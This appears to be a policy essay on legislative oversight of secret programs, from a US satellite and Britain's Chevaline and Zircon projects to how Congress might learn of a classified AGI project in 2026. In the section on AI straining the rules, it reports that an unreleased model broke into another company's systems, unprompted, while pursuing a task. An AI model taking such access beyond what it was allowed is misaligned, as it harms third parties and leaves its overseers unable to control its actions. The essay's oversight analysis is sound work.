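The satellite's supporters included the appropriators in both houses and the House Intelligence Committee. Peter Hoekstra, that committee's chairman, told UPI (2004) that calling a program unjustified "doesn't mean that there hasn't been oversight." He was right that a legislature can examine a program carefully and still fund it. But the outside reviews supported the Senate committee's position. At a 2007 hearing, published as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (2007), Senator Christopher Bond said that successive committee leaders had opposed one program since 2000, and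 that every outside technical review and the first Director of National Intelligence had recommended ending it. Bond did not name the program either, but Aftergood (2007), in *Intelligence Oversight Deflected by Appropriators*, took him to mean Misty.

Bond, a Missouri Republican who sat on both committees, blamed the division of work between them. The intelligence committee had almost 50 professional staff, while the defense appropriations subcommittee had fewer than six people working on intelligence. The subcommittee had just approved a bill of nearly half a trillion dollars in about 20 minutes. Aftergood also told Starks that a secret program's contractors have clearances and can lobby for it, while outside critics lack clearances.

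In October 2004 the Senate rejected a proposal to let its intelligence committee appropriate money, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2007 the intelligence and appropriations committees agreed instead to share information and attend each other's hearings. Senator Rockefeller praised the arrangement, but Senator Bond said it had failed on every point.

The executive branch finally canceled the satellite. In June 2007 Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, told a conference that he had just canceled a multibillion-dollar program, and the Associated Press confirmed that it was the satellite. The House Intelligence Committee had withdrawn its support a few weeks earlier, so the appropriators had lost their main allies. Bond said the delay had cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

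### What makes a cutoff hold

Public knowledge of a program seems almost essential for a ban that needs the votes of the whole Congress. Tunney could compare Angola with Vietnam in open debate, and Wyden could describe Total Information Awareness to voters, but on the satellite Wyden could only ask senators to request a briefing. The intelligence committees may have ended other programs through their annexes without anyone outside knowing, so the public record probably understates how often Congress stops secret work, especially small programs with no strong supporters.

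Authorizers and appropriators also have to agree on a ban, unless it is in the spending law itself. Tunney's amendment and section 8131 were in defense spending acts, so they bound the people who provided the money. The Senate Intelligence Committee's votes against the satellite were more like recommendations.

A ban should describe the activity it prohibits, because officials can easily rename a program. The Clark Amendment did this well. Section 8131 covered successors and components, which is better than banning only a name, but an agency could have argued that a similar system built from scratch was neither. A description can be too broad, though. A ban on searching large databases for patterns might also stop work on disease outbreaks. Congress can list exceptions, as it did for DARPA's four remaining projects, but they need to be public. The Boland amendments show that a ban must also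 clearly cover every part of the government, or officials will look for one it missed.

Someone then has to check that the work has stopped. Section 8131 required no report on what happened to the components, and the inspector general's review that December examined whether DARPA had built in proper safeguards. Harris learned of the transfers from intelligence sources and from documents he obtained, including the contractor's internal e-mails. Public contract records supported the story because they described the renamed projects in the same words as the old ones. If Congress had ordered an audit, an auditor with clearances could have compared the contracts from before and after the ban, including the classified ones, within months.

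## How did Britain hide a nuclear program from Parliament and most of the Cabinet?

Congress could cut off the CIA's money for Angola partly because voters elect it separately from the president. In Britain, the prime minister and other ministers sit in Parliament and hold office because they can normally win votes in the House of Commons. A member of the governing party who tried to end a secret program would be voting against the leaders who decide promotions. The Commons therefore approves the government's spending requests almost automatically.

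Other ministers are often a stronger check. The Cabinet, a group of about twenty senior ministers, is supposed to make important decisions together, and all its members must defend them in public. But the prime minister can give a subject to a smaller group and choose its members. From the late 1960s, such groups oversaw Chevaline, an upgrade to Britain's nuclear missiles that eventually cost about £1 billion. *Britain and the Chevaline Project* (Stoddart and Baylis, 2003) reports that the project remained secret even from many Cabinet members of four governments.

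### Attlee's atomic bomb

Clement Attlee, the Labour prime minister from 1945 to 1951, set the precedent for this secrecy. He first handled atomic energy through a Cabinet committee called GEN 75, according to the British Academy's *Chronology* of British nuclear policy. In October 1946 two of its members, Chancellor of the Exchequer Hugh Dalton and trade minister Stafford Cripps, argued that the country could not afford a uranium enrichment plant costing £30 million to £40 million. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin, who wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it," won the argument.

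On January 8, 1947, Attlee and five other ministers met as a new group, GEN 163, and authorized work on the bomb itself. The group never met again. It did not include Dalton or Cripps, the ministers most likely to ask about the cost.

In May 1948 the defense minister, A. V. Alexander, told the Commons that Britain was developing atomic weapons, and that saying more would not be in the public interest. Members now knew that the program existed but not how much it cost, because the government had hidden the spending. In December 1951, after returning as prime minister, Winston Churchill learned how Attlee had hidden it.

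Churchill's government showed that this much secrecy was unnecessary. On July 7, 1954, a Cabinet meeting on building a hydrogen bomb broke up in disarray, with some ministers complaining that nobody had consulted them. The Cabinet discussed the bomb's morality and cost the next day and approved building it on July 26. The government announced the decision in a public defense paper the following February.

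### What Chevaline was for

In 1963 Britain agreed to buy Polaris missiles from the United States for British submarines, which became its main nuclear force in 1969. By then the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads. British planners believed their weapons had to be able to destroy Moscow, according to a review of Stoddart's work published by ISSF, a forum for research on international security.

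Chevaline was meant to overwhelm the Soviet defenses with targets. Each missile would carry two warheads instead of three, which left room for more than two dozen decoys. A maneuvering carrier would spread the decoys in space, where Soviet radar could not easily tell them from warheads. Engineers also toughened the warheads to survive nearby nuclear explosions, since the Soviet interceptors carried nuclear warheads.

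Officials disagreed from the start about improving Britain's Polaris missiles. In December 1967 the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office supported it, but the Treasury and the Department of Economic Affairs wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons entirely. Prime Minister Harold Wilson's nuclear policy committee kept Polaris and ordered more studies. The next year Lord Rothschild, a member of an official inquiry into Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, dissented from the inquiry's findings and warned that improving the missiles would mean "additional open-ended expenditure." He was right about the cost, but Parliament had no chance to consider his warning.

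### The ministers who decided

Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister from 1970 to 1974, made the main decision with his foreign secretary, defense secretary and chancellor. They met on September 12, 1973, weeks before the research money was due to run out. The defense secretary, Lord Carrington, doubted that the US Congress would approve the sale of Poseidon, a newer American missile. On October 30 the four men approved development of what became Chevaline. The House of Commons knew nothing about the decision, so it had less influence on it than Congress did.

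Wilson returned to office in March 1974. On April 5, after talking to Foreign Secretary James Callaghan and Chancellor Denis Healey, he approved a related nuclear test, which took place in Nevada in May. Wilson wrote a paper about the test for the full Cabinet, but its members did not see the paper until September.

Officials reported in June that the project had already cost £50 million. In July a paper for the Cabinet's defense committee estimated the cost of improving Polaris at about £170 million over ten years. Wilson told the full Cabinet in November that the improvements would be "relatively cheap" and would not require a new generation of missiles. Some ministers objected, but the Cabinet agreed.

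Cabinet members therefore knew that some improvement was coming, even if many knew nothing about Chevaline itself. Wilson also had a political reason to choose his words carefully. Labour's manifesto for the October election said the party had renounced any move toward "a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons."

By 1977 the estimate had risen to £810 million, only partly because of inflation. At 1972 prices it was £494 million, more than twice the sum of the 1974 figure and the £50 million already spent. Callaghan, who had succeeded Wilson in 1976, decided with a small group of ministers to continue. The full Cabinet, which had accepted the improvement when it was expected to be cheap, did not get to decide whether to continue at the higher cost.

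### Parliament learns the price

The Conservatives won the election of May 1979. In June the new defense secretary, Francis Pym, told the Commons that the government would continue "the programme to modernise the present Polaris force," according to Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament. Members could not have guessed from this that the program cost £1 billion.

Pym told MPs about Chevaline on January 24, 1980, in what he said was the first Commons debate on nuclear weapons policy for 15 years. In his speech (Hansard, 1980), he gave the code name, described the upgrade in general terms and put the total cost at about £1,000 million. He also said that development was almost complete, so there was little left for the Commons to cancel. American congressional leaders had learned about the atomic bomb at an earlier stage, when its factories were half-built.

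Labour, by then in opposition, had kept the secret itself for most of the 1970s, so neither party could easily blame the other for the long silence. William Rodgers, Labour's defense spokesman and a former member of Callaghan's Cabinet, focused on the lack of information. He said people often had to go to Washington to find out what their own government was doing, and that security was "a cloak devised not for the convenience of Government."

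The debate ended with a vote of 308 to 52. A later government paper on replacing Polaris claimed that the House had "backed the Government's policy" by that margin. In August a member pointed out that the motion was only to adjourn the House (Hansard, 1980).

### Did the secrecy protect the missiles?

Pym said he could not discuss details of Chevaline even to correct mistaken reports about it. A week after the debate, the Labour MP Michael Meacher asked for Chevaline's annual costs. Pym refused because the figures would reveal the project's timetable, according to a written answer in Hansard (1980).

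Secrecy about the design was easy to defend, because Soviet engineers who knew how the decoys worked could have learned to recognize them. In the early years, they might also have learned from the timetable how long they had to improve their defenses. By 1980 this was a weak reason to hide past spending, since Pym had already announced that development was nearly finished and spending had passed its peak.

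Ministers had much less reason to hide the whole project. Pym told the Commons, "Deterrence is primarily about what the other side thinks." Soviet leaders could not be deterred by an improvement they had never heard of. In the same speech, before the government had chosen a replacement for Polaris, he estimated that one would cost £4,000 million to £5,000 million. The government later chose the American Trident missile. The Commons Defence Committee reviewed the Trident program every year from 1986 to 1994, according to British Pugwash's *The Case for Parliament to Scrutinise the UK’s Nuclear Weapons Programme*.

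Party politics probably explains much of the silence between 1974 and 1979. Labour was divided over nuclear weapons, and an announcement would have started a fight inside the party. Before it lost power, Heath's government had reportedly planned to make the project public.

### The £250 million rule

Chevaline's money had been part of the general defense budget, much as Congress hides CIA money in military accounts. Parliament's best chance of finding it was the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending and by custom has a chair from the opposition. The committee works with the National Audit Office (the British counterpart of GAO), whose head is called the comptroller and auditor general.

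The committee reported on Chevaline in 1982 and criticized the government for not telling Parliament much earlier about the project and its rising cost. The Ministry of Defence had given the committee an estimate of about £1,000 million, which combined past spending with future costs at September 1980 prices. Ministers later raised the figure to about £1,030 million, according to Hansard.

In 1982 the ministry began sending the committee a confidential statement each year on its major projects. According to Hansard's *Major Projects Expenditure*, the statement covered projects in full development or production that met the cost criteria, including a threshold of £250 million. From 1983 it also listed projects likely to qualify later, once the ministry had spent more than £10 million on preliminary work. The committee could therefore ask about a project before the government had spent most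 of the money. Chevaline would have qualified early, because its 1974 estimate was worth roughly £500 million at 1982 prices.

But even under the new system, the ministry could still withhold information about a project from the committee if the national interest required it, according to a memorandum attached to the committee's report on Chevaline (Hansard, 1987). For such a project, the ministry would inform the National Audit Office and give it access to the papers. The comptroller would then decide when to tell the committee's chairman.

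The committee's findings got little time in the full House. In March 1984 its chairman, Robert Sheldon, asked the Commons to take note of 46 reports, including the one on Chevaline, in a single motion (Hansard, 1984).

### The Zircon satellite

The exception became public in 1987 because of Zircon, a planned satellite for intercepting Soviet and other communications. The journalist Duncan Campbell learned about it while making a television series for the BBC. He reported that it would cost about £500 million and that the government had hidden it from Parliament despite the promises made after Chevaline. The BBC withdrew the Zircon episode that January, and Campbell published the story in the *New Statesman* magazine.

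Ann Clwyd, a Labour member, questioned ministers about the case for weeks. On March 2 Archie Hamilton, a junior defense minister, confirmed in answers in Hansard (1987) that the ministry had left Zircon out of its statement for national security reasons. He said it was the only qualifying project the ministry had excluded since 1982. The ministry had informed the National Audit Office, but Hamilton would not comment on the comptroller's dealings with the committee's chairman. When Clwyd asked whether the ministry would propose that the chairman be told about every excluded project, Hamilton said it would not.

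Ministers could reasonably argue that they had kept to the agreement, since the 1982 memorandum had warned of such exclusions. But a system created because of one secret program had left out the next one that ministers considered especially sensitive. The system was still an improvement, because auditors outside the ministry knew about Zircon and could read its files. The government canceled the satellite in 1987 because of its cost. Three years later the ministry was still telling the auditors, but not the committee, about its most secret projects, according to Hansard (1990).

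### Who examines nuclear spending now?

In April 2024, the Public Accounts Committee complained in *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* that Parliament still relied on "poorly codified procedures" for secret spending, including the 1982 agreement. The committee was particularly critical of confidential briefings for one or two people, which would leave the recipients as isolated as Senator Rockefeller was. In some cases there might be no record that a briefing had happened.

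The committee found large gaps in the scrutiny of spending on nuclear weapons and special forces. The part of the ministry responsible for nuclear work expected to spend £99.5 billion over ten years, 62 percent more than it had forecast a year earlier. Its annual report to Parliament was short and gave little detail. In 2024–25 nuclear work cost £10.9 billion, 18 percent of the defense budget, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*.

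The committee wanted the Commons to appoint a new select committee, with help from the National Audit Office, before the 2024 election. The government did not accept the idea until June 2026, and then only in part. The UK Government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026) proposes a committee that would examine nuclear programs and consider the auditors' reports on them. The prime minister would appoint its members, and it would not cover special forces. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, the UK Government (2026) adds that the new body would have no power to share information with other committees.

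The proposed committee would give Parliament a group of members with a continuing duty to follow nuclear spending, which it lacked throughout the Chevaline project. But the prime minister, who is responsible for the program, would choose the people who examine it.

### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain already has a committee of this kind for intelligence, the Intelligence and Security Committee. Parliament created it in 1994 to oversee the domestic security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ. A 2013 law strengthened the committee by requiring agencies to provide the information it requests unless a minister refuses, and by letting it examine some past operations. The law also extended its oversight to intelligence work in other departments, including two units in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet.

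The committee has nine members from both houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. They elect their own chair, which gives them some independence. In July 2020 the government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, as chair. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won the post with the votes of opposition members, and his party suspended him from its parliamentary group.

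The prime minister also reads each report before Parliament does. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) explains that agencies can ask for cuts and that the committee makes them justify each one. If the prime minister still thinks a passage would harm the agencies' work, the committee must remove it before publication. Asterisks show readers where text has been cut.

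These checks can take a long time. The committee finished its report on Iran in November 2023, and the checks were still going on in March 2025. The 2024 election caused part of the delay, because the committee ceases to exist when Parliament dissolves. Britain had no intelligence committee from May 30 to December 16 that year.

### A watchdog inside the Cabinet Office

The committee's staff work for its members, but the Cabinet Office employs them and controls their budget. After 2013, the committee therefore depended for its staff on a department it was supposed to oversee. The government agreed that the staff should move out of the Cabinet Office and promised to protect their independence in the meantime. According to the committee's annual report, officials had "completely ignored" those promises in recent years.

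In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee had a budget of £1.84 million and about 15 staff positions. For 2024–25 the Cabinet Office allowed it £1.425 million and nine positions, although the organizations it oversaw were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. In May 2025 the committee described an "oversight crisis" in its *Press Notice Covering the Work of the Committee* (2025) and warned that without more money it could not "keep its doors open."

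The committee also complained that its list of organizations to oversee was out of date. The government had moved some security work to departments outside the committee's remit. Other parliamentary committees covered those departments but could not routinely handle secret documents.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer met the committee in 2025, the first such meeting in more than ten years, and the government then increased the committee's budget. The committee's chairman, Lord Beamish, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that talks about moving its staff out of the Cabinet Office were continuing (Hansard, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026). In April a minister said the government had agreed to all the extra resources the committee requested (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). The extra money addresses the staff shortage, but the committee will not be independent while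 the Cabinet Office employs its staff.

The committee was also starting to decide what the government could keep from Parliament. This work made its independence more important, but the government employed the staff who helped with it. On February 4, 2026, the Commons used a humble address, a formal request to the king, to demand government papers about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) agreed with the Cabinet Office on how it would review proposed cuts to the papers. On March 5 it considered the first document and approved the cut.

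## Would today's rules reveal a classified AGI project to Congress?

Chevaline's money was part of the general defense budget, where Parliament was unlikely to find it. A secret AGI project might need little government money, because private companies already have the computers and researchers. If a US government department ran the project, the law would probably require officials to tell at least a few members of Congress. No law would clearly require them to do so if a company ran it under a voluntary agreement with the executive branch.

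The government already deals with AI companies partly in secret. In 2026 it set up a classified test for their models and a review process whose rules it decided not to publish. Reviewing a company's model is a much smaller project than building AGI, but the secrecy around it gives some idea of how much Congress might hear about a larger one.

### The classified test

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.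 They may decline, since the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The order does not require anyone to report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order also left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on money Congress had already approved. The intelligence committees could argue that the NSA must tell them about the tests because it has to keep the committees fully and currently informed of its intelligence activities. The NSA could answer that testing commercial software is not an intelligence activity. Even if the committees were right, the NSA would normally decide whether the work was significant enough to report.

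On August 4 officials showed companies a draft of the rules for reviewing models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials told the companies they would not publish the rules but would hold a public event to promote them, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

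The known details come from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the rules apply to state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The rules appear to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment where even the company's employees would have limited access.

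Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because they might teach people how to attack computer systems, and developers could train their models to pass them. These reasons do not explain why the public cannot know which models qualify or who conducts the reviews.

### The testing center and the task force

Members of Congress used to be able to learn about these models from public reports by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office that tested models. In June, according to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

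The US center for AI safety's halt in publishing seems to have mainly affected reports on American companies' models, the ones a secret American project would be most likely to use. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, but that is too broad. The center, then known as CAISI, released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that it had completed on July 8 (CAISI, 2026). Its parent agency, NIST, also lists a later item on another Chinese model and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027.

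The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Congress can find White House staff harder to question than Commerce Department officials, because presidents often claim privilege over their staff's advice.

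In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other problems. Clayton must keep the intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, but that duty probably doesn't cover a task force that also deals with consumer groups and churches.

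### What lawmakers heard

Congress has learned a good deal about advanced models from the companies that make them. In April OpenAI and Anthropic gave House Homeland Security Committee staff separate classified briefings on models with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In May Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model privately to the committee, and its Democrats also asked for a classified session, CyberScoop reported.

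Members of Congress found it harder to learn what the government was doing with the models. In March, senators wrote to AI companies asking which models they had supplied to the Defense Department, at what classification levels, and whether the companies would be responsible for telling Congress if the department used a model unlawfully (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). On May 1, the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology in classified systems. Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in a July letter that the department had provided "virtually no details" of the contracts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

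On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Several members of Congress said the following week that they had not yet received a formal briefing, according to *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026). *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Representative Liccardo, records that four House members, two from each party, asked the department for its legal authority and technical evaluations.

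The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. In August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, were still asking which officials made such decisions and by what standards. In their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they invited the administration to put any secret details in a classified annex. They also argued that Congress must be kept "fully apprised" when officials use powers it has delegated, but they cited no law requiring officials to brief them.

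### Has the government acknowledged an AGI project?

A classified review of private models exists, but the Manhattan-style project that the commission on China proposed in 2024 would go much further, because the government would pay to create AGI. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch.

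The public measures of 2026 do not acknowledge a classified AGI project. Executive Order 14409 deals with testing and computer security. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 5 directs national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff wide access to the most advanced models. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies are also about using the companies' technology.

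The absence of an AGI project from public documents is only weak evidence that none exists, because officials would keep an unacknowledged special access program (SAP) out of them. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have an existing body review "classified documents describing artificial general intelligence." Its sponsor evidently expected such documents to exist, but they could be intelligence assessments of China's progress.

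### Five homes for a $50 billion project

Suppose the president approves a classified AGI project that will cost $50 billion over five years. Its yearly cost of $10 billion would equal less than 1 percent of the fiscal 2027 defense spending bill, or about 12 percent of that year's request for national intelligence. It would also be smaller than the largely unexplained rise in that year's request for military intelligence, so outsiders could easily miss the project.

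The table assumes that officials formally restrict access to the project, and do not just classify it Top Secret.

| Where the project is | Main duty to Congress | Who is told | When | Must Congress provide money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department SAP | Notice of a new SAP | Defense committees, though some details may go only to their leaders | 30 days before it starts | Yes |
| Intelligence agency | Keep Congress "fully and currently informed" | Intelligence committees, though agencies sometimes tell only their leaders | During planning, if the agency considers it significant | Yes, with specific authorization |
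| Energy Department laboratory | Notice of a new SAP | Defense committees for nuclear weapons work; party leaders and the responsible committees for other work | 30 days before it starts, but the nuclear weapons agency can waive the wait | Yes |
| White House office | Notice and a briefing | Four party leaders | Notice 30 days before it starts, and a briefing before any spending | Yes, unless outsiders pay |
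| Company under a voluntary agreement | No clear duty | Possibly nobody | No deadline | No |

Congress would probably learn the most about an AGI project if the Pentagon ran it. The defense committees would receive notice and classified budget documents, and they have staff who know how to read them. But the committees have lost their legal right to annual reports on the costs and milestones of each special access program (SAP). Officials might avoid the notice by adding the project to an existing SAP as a new compartment and arguing that they had not started a new program.

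An intelligence agency would have the broadest duty to inform Congress, but also the most discretion over how it does so. Building AGI would not in itself be a covert action, so the president could not properly use the Gang of Eight rule. The agency might still brief only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, as the NSA did with its warrantless surveillance in 2001.

The rules for an Energy Department project would depend on the laboratory's work. The nuclear weapons agency can waive the 30-day wait, which makes it attractive to a president who wants to move quickly. The energy secretary also inherited a duty to keep congressional committees fully and currently informed, but could argue that this duty comes from atomic energy law and does not cover AI. The annual spending bill would be a better safeguard, because the appropriators who fund the laboratories would notice an extra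 $10 billion.

The White House faces the strictest rule on paper, but its own offices have far less than $10 billion a year to spend. It would need money from a department, which would involve the committees that oversee that department, or private money, which the National Security Council staff used to arm the contras. The four party leaders would also have trouble getting answers from presidential aides. In October the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on Trump's use of AI chatbots, including a reported conversation about capturing Venezuela's president. They argued that the chatbot exchanges were presidential records, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). As members of the minority, they could not issue a subpoena themselves.

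A company could build AGI with its own money and share it secretly with the government. Officials could offer help with security, access to secret data or lenient treatment under export rules, none of which would need a new appropriation. The law on restricted programs outside the main departments covers parts of the government, not companies. If a White House office directed the work, Congress could argue that the office was running a restricted program and had to tell the four leaders. That argument would be weak if the office only received progress reports.

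A committee could subpoena the company, but it would first have to suspect that the project existed, and the Justice Department might sue as it did in the AT&T case.

### How AI strains the existing rules

Private money weakens Congress's most reliable source of information, which is the executive branch's need to ask it for funding. The War Department briefed congressional leaders in 1944 because it was running out of money for the atomic bomb. Several of the largest technology companies have each invested more than $50 billion in a single year, so a president who worked with one of them might never have to ask Congress for money. Private employees are also less certain to have a legal way to warn Congress. The intelligence whistleblower procedure covers the agencies' employees and contractors, so it might not cover employees of a company that shares a model voluntarily.

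AI development also moves faster than Congress's procedures. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted restrictions on Anthropic's models within 18 days, which is shorter than the waiting period for a new SAP. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the model tests and the review process. Agencies usually begin preparing a budget more than a year before they can spend the money, so a committee relying on budget documents could be studying plans for a model that its developer had already replaced.

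The reporting rules also depend on officials starting a program or changing its status, but an AI model can become more dangerous without either. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to complete a task. Nobody had told it to break in, and OpenAI did not realize its model was responsible until several days after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Even a strict duty to inform Congress would not have helped during those days, because those required to report would not have known what to report.

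A classified project to find software flaws might produce a system that could also do AI research, and its managers could truthfully tell Congress that they had not started a new program. An atomic bomb project could not turn into a hydrogen bomb project by accident in this way. Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote that oversight must cover powerful models that companies use internally, and asked the Treasury secretary for a staff briefing within 60 days.

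Few people who work for Congress could tell what a briefing on such a system left out. After a demonstration of AI models with their safeguards removed, Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that "Congress is light years behind." The companies' briefings help, but like Bush's in 1944, they come from people with a stake in the program. The government's testing center could offer a second opinion, but its budget is only $10 million a year. Its British counterpart's budget is about eight times as large, according to the Associated Press, or almost six times, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days.

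### Could anyone hide the data centers?

Skeptics can argue that Congress would notice a large AGI project even if nobody reported it. If most of the $50 billion went into data centers, they might need about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Utilities would have to plan for it, neighbors would see the construction, and satellites could photograph the cooling equipment. Well-known researchers might also leave their jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected a secret American bomb project because papers on fission had disappeared from scientific journals.

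The AI industry also has many more outside observers than the Manhattan Project did. Reporters learned about the halt to the testing center's reports, and about much of the unpublished review process, from anonymous sources. A secret AGI project would probably leak in the same way, at least in part.

But Congress can see a building without knowing what is happening inside it, as with the works at Oak Ridge and the satellite agency's headquarters. An AGI project could rent part of a commercial data center, where its power use would look like any other large customer's. Its researchers could keep their current jobs, and their silence would attract little attention because leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret.

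Physical evidence is therefore most useful for detecting a project that needs new government buildings and a new workforce. That project would also need money from Congress, so some members would probably already know about it. A company that used its existing data centers and staff would give outsiders much less to notice, and it would also have no clear duty to tell Congress.

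## How could Congress oversee a classified AGI project?

Congress could close many of these gaps with ordinary legislation, and several senators want to start by creating a committee on AI. They made most of their proposals in the weeks after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses. The senators were thinking mainly about AI companies, so Congress would have to add rules for a secret government project.

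### The proposals so far

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed the committee most like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE). It would be a bipartisan committee of both houses on AI safety, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). In a post on December 7, Slotkin (2026) wrote that it should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry." A committee cannot pass laws by itself, but the JCAE could send bills to the floor of both houses, and Slotkin presumably wants the new committee to have the same power.

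Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate, also wants a joint committee. It would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation. Existing committees would oversee the AI industry more closely (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

Other senators prefer a Senate-only committee. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea again in a November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted a committee with "power and resources" that would complement the existing ones, but did not mention subpoenas, bills or classified information. He also wrote that it would help in "positioning Democrats as the party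 Americans trust," which is a poor start for a committee that would need Republican support to survive a change of majority.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* for a joint committee on automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. A committee this narrow would threaten fewer existing committees, and automated research is among the things a secret AGI project would most likely attempt.

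Zoë Baird, a former head of the Markle Foundation, proposes starting with a temporary commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). Its members would be committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts, and its first report would be due in six months. It would consider the government's role, developers' responsibilities, how to share information about risks, and agreements with other countries. Baird models it on the commissions that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War and after September 11. Such a commission could design a system of oversight but would disband before it could run one. Congress also never created the joint intelligence committee that the 9/11 Commission recommended, which is discouraging for any commission that asks Congress to reorganize itself.

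*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, selected executive officials, and the project's own auditors and risk monitors, but not to Congress. Congress would also have to rely on others to learn what the board had decided.

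### Three bills about AI companies

Congress is also considering three bills on advanced AI: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing a model. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have required independent audits, reports of safety incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

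Most of these are duties that developers would owe to the executive branch, not duties that the executive would owe to Congress. A regulator could learn that a model is dangerous and withhold that from the committees, as the Atomic Energy Commission withheld the safety report on the Lake Erie reactor. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the new regulator to keep named committees fully and currently informed, including about models it reviews in secret.

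A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would also miss a classified project, which might never release anything.

### One committee or several?

A single joint committee would limit the number of people who know the secret and prevent officials from telling different stories to different committees. Members would also have time to learn the subject. But when several committees share oversight, one sometimes catches what another misses, as an appropriations subcommittee did with the Lake Erie report.

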